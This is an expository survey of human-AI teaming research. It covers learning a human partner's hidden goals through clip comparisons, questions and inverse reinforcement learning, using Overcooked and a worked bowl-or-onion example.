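# Eliciting human preferences and measuring human adaptation in human-AI teams

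## A shared task in which only the human knows the goal

Human-AI teaming is the study of tasks that a person and an AI system, called the agent, carry out together, where both act in the same surroundings and affect the result. Usually the person decides what counts as doing the task well. For example, when a household robot helps someone cook, the cook knows whether the soup should be onion or tomato, and the robot has to find out.

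Besides knowing the goal, the agent needs some idea of what the person will do next and whether the person will adapt to the agent's actions. To learn the goal, researchers have mainly asked people to compare clips of behaviour or inferred it from what people do. To study people's actions and adaptation, they have had people and agents play simple games together and recorded who adjusted to whom.

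A partner's habits matter far more in cooperation than in competition. Programs for games such as Go learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), and then beat human experts they had never played in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small games to explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the players share a score. The program assumes the human will choose the best branch, worth 8, but the human chooses another and both get 1.

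### The game and its vocabulary

The standard model of such a task is a two-player Markov game with a shared reward. The state of the task is where both cooks stand, what they are holding, and what is in each pot. At each step, each player chooses an action, and both receive the same number of points. "Markov" means that the next state, which may be partly random, depends only on the present state and the actions just taken. Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, proposed games of this kind as a general model for coordinating several decision-makers who share one measure of success.

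In symbols, S is the set of states, A the set of the agent's actions and B the set of the human's. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agent does a and the human does b. The reward function R(s, a, b) gives the points. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less, so that the team's total is

R(s₀, a₀, b₀) + γR(s₁, a₁, b₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, b₂) + …

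With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 points ten steps from now counts for about 7. The two players' joint behaviour is the sequence of states and pairs of actions they produce.

In an ordinary cooperative game both players know the reward R, but here only the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a reward parameter that the human observes and the agent does not. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) builds on that game with an agent that sees no points during play and has to learn the reward from the human's answers to questions about joint behaviour.

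A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Situation" can mean the whole history of play or only the present state, and the choice matters for studying adaptation, which is a change in the human's behaviour caused by the agent's behaviour. Bhambri and colleagues allow for history in principle but then restrict policies to the present state. This makes the human's policy fixed. The person may respond to a bowl on the counter, but does so with the same probabilities whether the agent has been helpful or useless up to then. A model with fixed policies cannot represent adaptation unless the state itself includes a record of past play.

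Let g be the agent's policy, h the human's, and J(g, h) their expected total score. The best response to h is the policy g that maximises J(g, h). An agent that does not know which partner it will meet can instead maximise the average of J over a set of possible partners. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that the resulting policy may score lower with a given partner than a policy made for that partner alone, because the agent spends part of the game working out which partner it has.

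A convention is one of several workable ways to divide a task, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, separate conventions from rules with a game in which two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they pull the same one. If only one lever gives points, the rules determine the choice, and any sensible partner will pull it. If two levers give equal points, nothing in the task favours either, and the pair has to settle on one through repeated play.

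Sriraman and colleagues turn this into a test on scores. Two policies p and p′ within one convention must satisfy

J(p, p′) ≥ min(J(p, p), J(p′, p′)) − ε,

where ε is small, so that mixing them costs next to nothing. Policies from different conventions must satisfy

J(p, p′) ≤ min(J(p, p), J(p′, p′)) − δ,

where δ is larger than ε, so that a mismatch costs more. Their everyday comparison is with languages: two people who both speak French and Finnish can work in either, but not with one of them speaking each. Agreement of this kind does not come easily to mixed teams. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs, and in the mixed pairs people often proposed conventions that the AI partner did not adopt.

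### Overcooked

The usual test bed is a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. In the version that Carroll and colleagues built, two players move about a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. Each player has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. For example, the players get in each other's way in Cramped Room, while in Counter Circuit they do better to pass onions across a counter than to carry them around it.

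Sixty people then each played with one of three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained within a population of other agents, and one trained with a crude model of human play. Carroll and colleagues had recorded about 16 games between people in each layout. They fitted the human model to some of these games and used the rest to fit a second model, which served as the test partner in simulation. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than either of the others, though its advantage was smaller than in simulation. They guess that people made up some of the difference by learning to get good play out of the worse agents.

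In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately and then paired them up. In the Counter Circuit layout, an agent averaged 163 points with its own copy and 59 with one trained separately. The second score rose to 140 when training games started from states that had come up in games between separately trained agents. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions. This conclusion fits the results in Forced Coordination, where the gap between the two scores fell from 61 points to 8, better than those in Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71.

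OvercookedV2, their replacement, hides information from the players, so they have to read each other's behaviour. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, have since achieved the best scores with unseen partners on all six layouts they tried. Their language models write a policy as program code and revise it after trial games. In one kitchen, self-play agents had scored 195 with copies of themselves and 40 with unseen partners, while programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 213 and 211. But the unseen partners were other programs, not people, and every model's task description stated what earned points, so the test did not involve a hidden goal. *DuoCook* (2026), a newer benchmark with 20 kitchen maps, has a single model control both cooks, so neither has an unknown partner.

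### Required and optional cooperation

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a task as requiring cooperation if the team can complete it but no single member can. For example, delivering a parcel to an address in another city, away from the airport, takes a plane to reach the city and a truck to reach the address. Deciding whether a task requires cooperation is computationally intractable in general, but in a small kitchen it can be seen from the layout. Forced Coordination requires cooperation because neither cook can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit does not, because one cook can do everything.

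*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) paired people with four kinds of trained agent in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts and counted useful hand-overs. A hand-over counted as useful if one player's action made the other's possible, the object ended up contributing to the goal, and the players had not merely passed it back and forth. The correlation between the score and the number of useful hand-overs was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, so a high score in Counter Circuit was weak evidence that the two players had worked together.

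In Counter Circuit, the agents also failed to take up between 70 and 98 percent of their human partners' openings, depending on the agent, compared with 37 to 41 percent in Forced Coordination. These figures should be read with some care, because the measure counts an onion on the counter as an opening whether or not the person meant it as one. Also, ignoring an offer or making none is not always a mistake.

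### A bowl or an onion

A simplified version of the cooking task of Bhambri and colleagues shows why. The person can take a bowl that the agent has passed or fetch one from a dispenser. The agent makes one choice, whether to pass a bowl or fetch an onion.

| | The human takes a passed bowl | The human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes a bowl | 10 points | 0 points |
| Agent fetches an onion | 6 points | 6 points |

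The human takes a passed bowl with probability q. Passing therefore earns 10q + 0(1 − q) = 10q points on average, and fetching an onion earns 6, so passing is better when 10q > 6, or q > 0.6. Passing earns an average of 8 points with a person who takes the bowl eight times in ten, but only 3 with a person who takes it three times in ten, in which case the agent should fetch the onion. The goal is the same in both cases, so an agent that knows every number in the table also needs to know whether q is above 0.6.

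The agent may not know the numbers in the table, which represent what the human wants. If this person values a passed bowl at 15 points, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of a wrong guess in the game Overcooked. The kitchen takes orders for onion soup and tomato soup. Onion soup needs fewer moves, so an agent whose training partners all tried to maximize the official score learned to make only onion soup. When paired with a person who wanted to make tomato soup, it kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worthless.

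The AI may also not know what the human will do, which here means q. People play differently even when they all want the same points. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) compared people's play in Overcooked with a set of conventions that its training method had found. Twenty players mostly followed one convention, three another and two a third, and nobody followed any of them perfectly.

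The human's behaviour alone cannot identify the goal. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone. The result is weaker than it sounds, since a reward of zero everywhere would justify any policy, but this also shows why observing the policy is not enough to identify the reward. For example, someone who leaves the bowl on the counter may prefer the dispenser or may not have seen the bowl.

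Finally, q may depend on what the agent has done. Suppose one person takes each of the first two passed bowls with probability 0.3, then notices the pattern and takes each later one with probability 0.9. Over ten rounds without discounting, an agent that always passes earns an average of 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78 points with this person, against 60 for fetching onions. With a second person, whose q stays at 0.3, always passing earns an average of only 30. The agent cannot tell the two people apart before the third passed bowl, so if it only fetches onions, it never learns which one it is working with. This problem does not arise in what Bhambri and colleagues call Specified Orchestration, where the human has one acceptable policy and the agent has full access to it.

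An agent can learn to score highly while leaving all the adapting to its human partner, because the team earns the same points whoever gives way. Carroll and colleagues saw this in Coordination Ring, where self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person moved aside. The agent trained with a model of human play tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

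## Asking people to compare joint behaviour

Few people can tell an agent the numbers in the bowl table, such as how many points a passed bowl is worth. Most find it easier to watch two short clips of the team at work and pick the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to such choices and then trains a policy on it. AI companies train chatbots with the same method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Choices between clips of a team are harder to interpret than choices between chatbot answers, because the person judging the clips also acts in them.

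### From choices to a reward function

Training repeats six steps:

1. The agent and the person act, and the program stores each state with the two actions they took in it.
2. The program cuts two clips of equal length from this store and shows them to the person.
3. The person picks one, and the program records the choice as a label.
4. The program adjusts a reward model, usually a neural network that scores states and actions, so that its scores fit the labels.
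5. It goes back over the stored experience and replaces the old scores with those of the new model.
6. It updates the agent's policy to earn a higher score.

Step 4 relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Add up the model's rewards over each clip and call the sums R₁ and R₂. The probability that the person chooses the first clip is then

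P(first clip) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the sums are 3 and 2, this comes to 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73 percent. Only the gap between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 also give 73 percent. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 4 gives 98 percent.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicted a choice. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person picked. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training lowers the average loss over all the labels, and surprising choices move the scores most. Picking the second clip pushes the gap between the two scores down 2.7 times as hard as picking the first pushes it up.

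A choice between two clips shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, and in the bowl example the size of the preference matters. One person might value a passed bowl that they take at 10 points, and another might value it at 15. Both rank that bowl above an onion (6 points), and an onion above a bowl they ignore (0 points). If neither makes mistakes, they give the same labels for every pair of one-round clips. But the threshold for passing a bowl is q = 0.6 with the first person and 0.4 with the second.

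Longer clips can distinguish the two people. If one clip shows a bowl taken and a bowl ignored, and the other shows two onions, the first person compares 10 points with 12 and picks the onions, while the second compares 15 with 12 and picks the bowls. Human inconsistency also helps, because under the Bradley-Terry formula people choose less consistently between clips they value almost equally. With a scripted judge that always picks the clip with the higher hidden reward, like the one in Bhambri and colleagues' simulations, the agent has to rely on well-chosen pairs.

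### PEBBLE with two players

Bhambri and colleagues built their method on PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021 for a single agent with a human judge. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without any labels, trying to reach as many different states as it can, so that the person has varied clips to compare from the start. PEBBLE then follows the six steps above.

The relabelling in step 5 matters because PEBBLE's policy learns from old experience as well as new. Suppose the reward model at first gives a high score to standing next to the pot, and later labels correct this. Without relabelling, the stored steps would keep their high scores and the agent would go on learning to stand there. Relabelling rescores all the stored steps with the updated reward model, so each new batch of choices also corrects what the agent learns from its earlier experience.

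Extending the method to a team changes only a few lines. At the start of each episode, the program picks a policy the human is willing to carry out, and the human follows it while the agent controls its own half of the task. The program stores both actions at every step, and the label applies to the joint clip. The reward model then gives a single score that combines the task goal with the person's preferences about both players' behaviour.

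This requires much more work from the person than judging alone, because they also have to act throughout training. In the robot-walking tasks, Bhambri and colleagues allowed up to 1,400 comparisons, in sessions of 14, with 10,000 steps of practice between sessions. At ten seconds each, the comparisons would take about four hours. Training lasted about a million steps in one of these tasks, so acting throughout it at one action per second would take more than eleven days without a break. Bhambri and colleagues therefore also tried supplying the human's actions for only part of the training, and the agent did much worse.

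No person acted as the teammate or labelled clips in these simulations. To get the human's actions, Bhambri and colleagues trained one controller for the simulated robot's whole body, such as both legs of a walker. They then used the controller's right-leg actions as the human's and trained the agent to move the left leg. The labels came from the simulator's reward. A partner policy that fit the scripted human was therefore known to exist, and no clips were mislabelled, so the results show what the algorithm can do under near-ideal conditions.

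### Credit between teammates

Suppose in one clip the agent passes a bowl and the person takes it. In another, the agent fetches an onion and the person walks to the dispenser. The person picks the first clip. The label is the same whether they liked the pass, their own shorter walk, or just that the soup was ready sooner.

The labels also leave open how reward is spread over time, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the sum over a clip. A total of 3 over 50 steps fits the labels equally well as 0.06 per step or as 3 on the last step. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found almost flat rewards within each clip when a single robot learned to close a box, and gave more weight to steps that resembled expert behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found sharp spikes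 in the rewards and added a penalty for sudden changes between neighbouring steps. They also warn that expert teams often open with the same moves, so a reward model may learn to reward the opening instead of the result.

Neither remedy separates the two players' contributions. Comparisons that vary one player's behaviour at a time do this better. If the agent passes a bowl in both clips and the person takes it in only one, the choice must concern what the person did. Even then, credit cannot always be divided between the players. In the bowl table, the person's willingness to take a bowl adds 10 points if the agent has passed one and nothing if it has fetched an onion. Adding a fixed score for each player's action cannot reproduce this, so the reward model has to score the two actions together or use a state that shows whether a bowl is waiting.

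*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGPIE, a method in which each agent has its own teacher, who compares clips only by that agent's contribution. MAGPIE fits one Bradley-Terry reward model per agent and adds up their outputs. Each model takes all the agents' actions as input, so it can represent cases like the bowl.

They prove that a joint policy that maximises this sum is an equilibrium in the earlier sense (a Nash equilibrium). One of the proof's strong assumptions is that a teacher prefers a change in one agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the whole team's return, which requires the teacher to have already solved the credit problem.

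In the experiments, hand-written rules took the place of human teachers. One task was a phone production line with three stages, and the rule for the first stage already included a penalty for overloading the second. Each teacher labelled 300 pairs in every round of feedback, which would be a lot of work for a person. In all four tasks, MAGPIE trained on these labels came close to the performance of an algorithm trained on the true reward.

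MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from one label per team clip, but the comparison favoured MAGPIE. Whenever the teachers disagreed, Mu and colleagues gave the other methods a random label, to imitate a human judge who cannot keep track of the whole team. That may be fair for a large team, but a person watching two cooks in a small kitchen can probably consider what each cook does and choose fairly consistently.

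In some tasks, a team can also reach an equilibrium and still score less than it could. In the bowl example, an agent that fetches onions and a person who ignores passed bowls are in equilibrium at 6 points, although they would earn 10 if the agent passed bowls and the person took them. If only the agent changes, the score falls to 0, and if only the person changes, it stays at 6, so improving one player at a time can get stuck there. MAGPIE's practical version can escape this equilibrium because it trains all the players together, but in a human-AI team the program cannot retrain the person.

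A different approach does without the reward model. An agent needs rewards only to work out how good an action is in the long run, a quantity called its Q-value. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, run this calculation backwards. If Q(s, a, b) is the long-run value of a pair of actions and V(s′) the value of the state that follows, then

R(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − γV(s′),

averaged over the possible next states. For example, if a pair of actions is worth 10 and leads to a state worth 5, then with γ = 0.9 it must have earned 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 points at once. O-MAPL puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward, so the labels train the Q-values directly. Each player then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with most weight on those that were part of a good joint action.

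Skipping the reward model removes a stage in which errors can build up. In one StarCraft II battle, O-MAPL won 74 percent of games, against 64 percent for a method that first learned a reward model. In another, it won 93 percent against 49 percent. A simpler variant, which adds up the players' Q-values with equal weights, won 71 and 94 percent on the same two battles. This suggests that most of the gain came from skipping the reward model and little from dividing credit better among the players. The results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 12 to 25 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

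Bui and colleagues report that no human-labelled preference data existed for tasks with several agents. To create labels, they either marked the clip from the better-trained team as preferred or asked the language model GPT-4o to choose. GPT-4o's labels led to higher win rates than the rule-based labels in most tasks. Like MAGPIE, their method, O-MAPL, trains a policy for every player. In a human-AI team, the policy it learns for the human would only be advice.

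### Why examples of good teamwork are not enough

Starting from recordings of teams that already work well avoids the slow process of collecting clips while the agent learns, but the recordings may be too similar for comparisons to be useful. If every recording shows the agent passing a bowl and the person taking it, all the clips are worth 10 points. Comparing them reveals nothing, so the agent never learns that an ignored bowl is worth 0 or an onion 6.

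For a single learner, good examples can be enough if the data also allow useful comparisons. The learner can be pessimistic about everything the data do not show and stick to the best behaviour that they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that this breaks down with several players. Let U(π) measure how uncertain the rewards and transitions remain, given the data, along the path that a joint policy π would take. They distinguish three conditions for an equilibrium π*:

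| Coverage | What must be small | What the data must show |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | U(π*) | The equilibrium itself |
| Unilateral | The largest U when one player departs from π* | The equilibrium and every departure by one player |
| Uniform | The largest U over all joint policies | Everything the players could do |

Unilateral coverage is enough to find an equilibrium from recordings, but single-policy coverage is too weak. The counterexample uses two games with two actions per player. In both games, two of the four action pairs give a reward of 0.5. The other two give 1 and 0 in one game, and these rewards are swapped in the other. The games have different equilibria, but recordings that contain only the pairs with a reward of 0.5 look the same in both. An algorithm given only these recordings must therefore get the equilibrium wrong in at least one game.

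In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the argument does not carry over directly to a team that shares a reward. If one program controls both teammates, they amount to a single learner, and cautious imitation of the best joint behaviour can work. In a human-AI team, data on departures from that behaviour still matter, because the program controls only one player and the human will sometimes do something else.

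Unilateral coverage is enough to find an equilibrium but can be too little to find the best response to a person who does not play it. In the bowl example, it supplies three of the four cells in the table: 10 points when both cooperate, 0 when only the person departs, and 6 when only the agent does. These are enough to confirm that passing and taking is an equilibrium. But if the person takes a passed bowl only three times in ten, the agent also needs the missing cell, x, in which both depart. With this person, passing averages 3 points and fetching an onion averages 0.3 × 6 + 0.7x. If x is 6, as in the table, the agent should fetch the onion, but if x were 0, fetching would average only 1.8 points and passing would be better.

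Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the data in several games, including Overcooked. They made four sets of 960 recordings from different mixtures of play and simulated the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Recordings in the data set | Average score in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| Expert pairs only | 3 |
| ¾ expert pairs, ¼ random play | 35 |
| ½ expert pairs, ¼ an expert with a weaker partner, ¼ random play | 222 |
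| ¼ each of expert pairs, an expert with a weaker partner, weaker pairs and random play | 239 |

The score for expert pairs alone was very low because there was hardly anything to compare. The rise from 35 to 222 is more informative, because it came from replacing a third of the expert recordings with recordings in which one partner was weaker. Including worse teamwork therefore improved the training data.

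The pattern did not hold in every game. In a game where the players spread out to cover landmarks, all four mixtures gave about the same score, and in a chasing game expert play mattered more than variety. Good coverage was also not enough by itself. Without a penalty for actions that were rare in the data, the agents scored 0 in Overcooked even with the most varied recordings. The weaker partners were agents whose training had stopped early, and they may not make the mistakes that people make.

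Researchers collecting data from a real kitchen team should keep the awkward sessions, in which the person ignores the bowl or the agent fails to pass one. If there are none, they may have to produce some on purpose.

### When some of the labels are wrong

People sometimes press the wrong key, lose interest or misread a clip. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study a much worse case, in which an attacker sees the whole data set and changes the clips and labels in a fraction ε of it at will. They ask how far the learned policy can be from an equilibrium, measured by what players could gain by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs.

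The bound on this gap grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover everything the players could do (full coverage), but with √ε if they cover only the equilibrium and departures from it by one player (unilateral coverage). For ε = 0.01, the two terms are about 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying by factors that depend on the task. To halve the bound, the number of bad samples has to fall to roughly half under full coverage, but to a quarter under unilateral coverage. Varied data therefore make it harder for a few bad labels to mislead the agent, as well as filling in the reward table.

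These are upper limits on the damage from a deliberate attack, and honest mistakes should do less harm. The algorithms behind these limits that search for a Nash equilibrium take too long to run in general, so Nika and colleagues offer a faster one that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium.

A change in a person's preferences can distort a reward model in a similar way, even when every label is correct. If a person prefers onion soup for the first hundred comparisons and tomato soup for the next hundred, a reward model fitted to all two hundred will give the two soups nearly equal rewards, as if the person hardly cared which soup it was.

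### Asking in words

The person could clear this up with one sentence: "I'm making tomato soup now, and I'll get my own bowls." This gives the agent both the new goal and the division of work, provided it can understand the sentence and act on it.

Language models have made it practical to learn people's preferences by asking them questions. Older dialogue systems asked about one attribute at a time, updated their estimate of the user's preferences and made a recommendation. Language models can also write open-ended questions, or choose the question that should be most informative. Researchers now build test tasks around this kind of questioning. *AcCoRD* (2026) is a benchmark for language-model agents that work with users whose preferences change during the task. In earlier benchmarks, an agent might have to find out what the user wanted, but the user's preferences did not change.

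In a team, the agent also has to turn the answer into a plan. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), a language model reads what teammates say and passes it as evidence to a separate planner, which works out what to do next. The paper also discusses earlier agents that ask for help when they are stuck or unsure about the task. Their questions are mostly about facts, such as where the dishes are. Whether the person wants a dish passed at all is a question about preferences, and the person may not have thought about it before.

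The two ways of asking suit different kinds of preference. Comparing clips lets people react to behaviour they would struggle to describe, such as an agent cutting across their path a little too often. But each choice gives at most one bit of information and doesn't reveal the reason for it. In a spoken answer, people can give the reason and name the player concerned, though they are usually vague about amounts. "Keep out of my way" doesn't specify how far back the agent should stay, or how many soups the person would give up for the extra room.

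Comparing clips requires recorded behaviour and time to watch it, though the person can do this after work. Answering a question takes a few seconds but may interrupt someone in the middle of a task. No published study appears to have compared the two methods on the same team task, so nobody knows how many clip comparisons a good question can replace.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between clips of a robot driving around obstacles and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons from 350 comparisons labelled by people. A robot trained on the task reward alone reached its goal without a collision in 67.5 percent of trials, compared with 77.5 percent for one that also used the learned human reward. This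 shows that the human labels were useful, but it doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the reward model learned from both the choices and the reasons.

The robot in that study worked alone. In a team, the list of reasons could include "I liked the agent's pass" and "I liked my own route", which would address the credit problem but require one more click. The agent would still not learn how often the person takes a passed bowl. Someone who prefers the clip with the pass and sincerely promises to take every bowl may still walk to the dispenser seven times out of ten.

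## Inferring goals from what people do

What people do can be better evidence of their goals than what they say they will do, and an agent working beside someone can observe their actions without interrupting to ask questions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses these observations to infer a reward function that would make the person's behaviour a good choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

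Their version assumes the person acts optimally. A reward then fits the observations if, in every state, the person's action is worth at least as much in the long run as any alternative. Many rewards fit, because doubling a reward that fits, or adding a constant to it, produces another that fits.

Bayesian versions allow for mistakes and keep track of how uncertain the answer is. The agent starts with a belief about which rewards are likely, and it needs a model of how often a person with a given reward r would choose each action. The usual model is

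P(b | s, r) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, b) is the long-run value of action b under r, and β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to actions instead of clips. At β = 0 the person acts at random. At β = 1, an action worth 2.2 points more than the only alternative has a probability of 0.9.

Suppose there are two kinds of people. Those who prefer a passed bowl take it with probability 0.9, and those who prefer their own dispenser take it with probability 0.1. The agent starts with even odds, passes a bowl, and the person takes it. By Bayes' rule, the belief that this person prefers passing rises to

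0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90.

### Giving way or preferring

The figure of 0.1 treats the bowl as if it had appeared on the counter by itself. In fact the agent put it there, and someone who would rather use the dispenser may take the bowl to be polite or to clear the counter. Suppose these people give way half the time and otherwise act as before. They then take the bowl with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the belief rises only to

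0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55) = 0.62.

An agent whose model leaves out giving way makes a larger mistake with every bowl.

| What the person does | Belief that they prefer passing, without giving way in the model | With giving way in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one bowl | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Takes three bowls in a row | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| Leaves one bowl | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Once the model includes giving way, a refusal is stronger evidence than an acceptance. A bowl left on the counter shifts the odds by a factor of 4.5, while a bowl taken shifts them by a factor of only 1.6.

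More observations will show whether a person likes being passed bowls or is just giving way only if the agent knows how often people give way. Someone who prefers the dispenser but gives way eight times in nine accepts nine passed bowls in ten, as often as someone who likes being passed bowls. If the agent keeps passing bowls in the same way, it can't tell these two people apart, however long it watches. It mistakes giving way for a preference, so it keeps passing, and each bowl the person accepts makes it more confident. To separate the two explanations, the agent has to vary its own behaviour.

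### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two other objections to the standard method. One is that a robot that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The other is that people who do a task efficiently are often poor teachers. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are.

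Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the game described earlier, in which only the person knows the fixed reward parameter, θ, and the agent holds a belief about it. The person and the agent share the same reward, so the person gains by teaching the agent.

A person can get a better result by choosing actions that inform the robot, as a small example shows. The person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the person mainly wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of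 each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid with 500 random reward settings, using a simulated person. By every measure, the demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward. They worked best when the robot expected the person's choices to be moderately noisy. A robot that expected perfect play could not distinguish between rewards that lead to the same best path.

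Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, because each has to consider everything the other may have seen. In this game the only private information is θ, so the problem can be simplified by introducing a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the agent an action and the person a rule, such as "fetch an onion if you want onion soup, and a tomato if you want tomato soup". The coordinator faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so a kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible soups has 2,000 hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the present state and the agent's belief about θ.

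The problem is still large because the coordinator chooses among rules, not just actions. With six actions per player, it has 6² × 6 = 216 choices at each step for two soups and about 363 million for ten.

The reduction also assumes that the person and the agent start from the same prior and agree on a joint plan before the person learns θ. The person must then follow the plan exactly, which includes tracking the agent's current beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both players this way, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies. The person in this model adapts to the agent only as the plan prescribes, so the agent never has to find out how they adapt.

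The cost of leaving out this teaching can be severe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side. This was the only good move for the first shape but one of two good moves for the second, so a robot that assumes the person acts as if alone uses likelihoods of 1 and ½. If its belief in the first shape was p, it becomes

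p / (p + ½(1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + p).

With p = 0.2, the new belief is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Whenever p is below ⅓, a person who wants the first shape cannot prevent this with any move, no matter how rational the robot assumes they are.

The person can solve this by choosing a block with the robot's interpretation in mind, provided the robot expects this. A block at the side then stands for the first shape and a block on top for the second, so a single move shows which shape the person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Their proof assumes perfectly rational players, and their only tests of the method were calculations.

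Earlier critics had warned that a robot that treats every action as a deliberate signal goes wrong if the person is not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more readily to what the person does. Politeness strengthens the critics' case, because if someone took a bowl just to be polite, the robot would read this as a clear sign that they liked it.

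*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer to how independent players arrive at matching policies. The two players learn separately over many rounds, and in the long run they earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The person's algorithm changes policy rarely, which gives the agent's algorithm time to adapt. The result assumes that the person runs the prescribed algorithm and that the agent sees the points after each round, which it could not do if only the person knew the score.

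### Changing what the person faces

An agent can also learn faster by choosing its own actions well. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) have the agent commit to a policy at the start of each episode. The person sees this policy and responds to it. From the person's side, the agent is then just part of the surroundings. If g is the agent's policy, the person faces the transition probabilities

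P_g(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ g(a | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

Each choice of g therefore puts the person in a different world with the same reward, and the agent can choose worlds in which the person's behaviour is informative. For example, if a room has only one door, the agent learns nothing about where the person wants to go by watching them leave. If the agent unlocks a second door, it can learn from which one they choose.

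The same point can be put in terms of constraints. Let V(s′) be the long-run value of the next state under a candidate reward. If the person responds optimally with the action b*, the candidate fits only if

Σ P_g(s′ | s, b*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P_g(s′ | s, b) V(s′)

for every state s and every alternative b, where the sums run over the next states s′. A new policy g changes the probabilities and so gives new inequalities, which can rule out more rewards. If the agent's actions hardly affect what happens next, the new inequalities nearly repeat the old ones, and the agent learns little.

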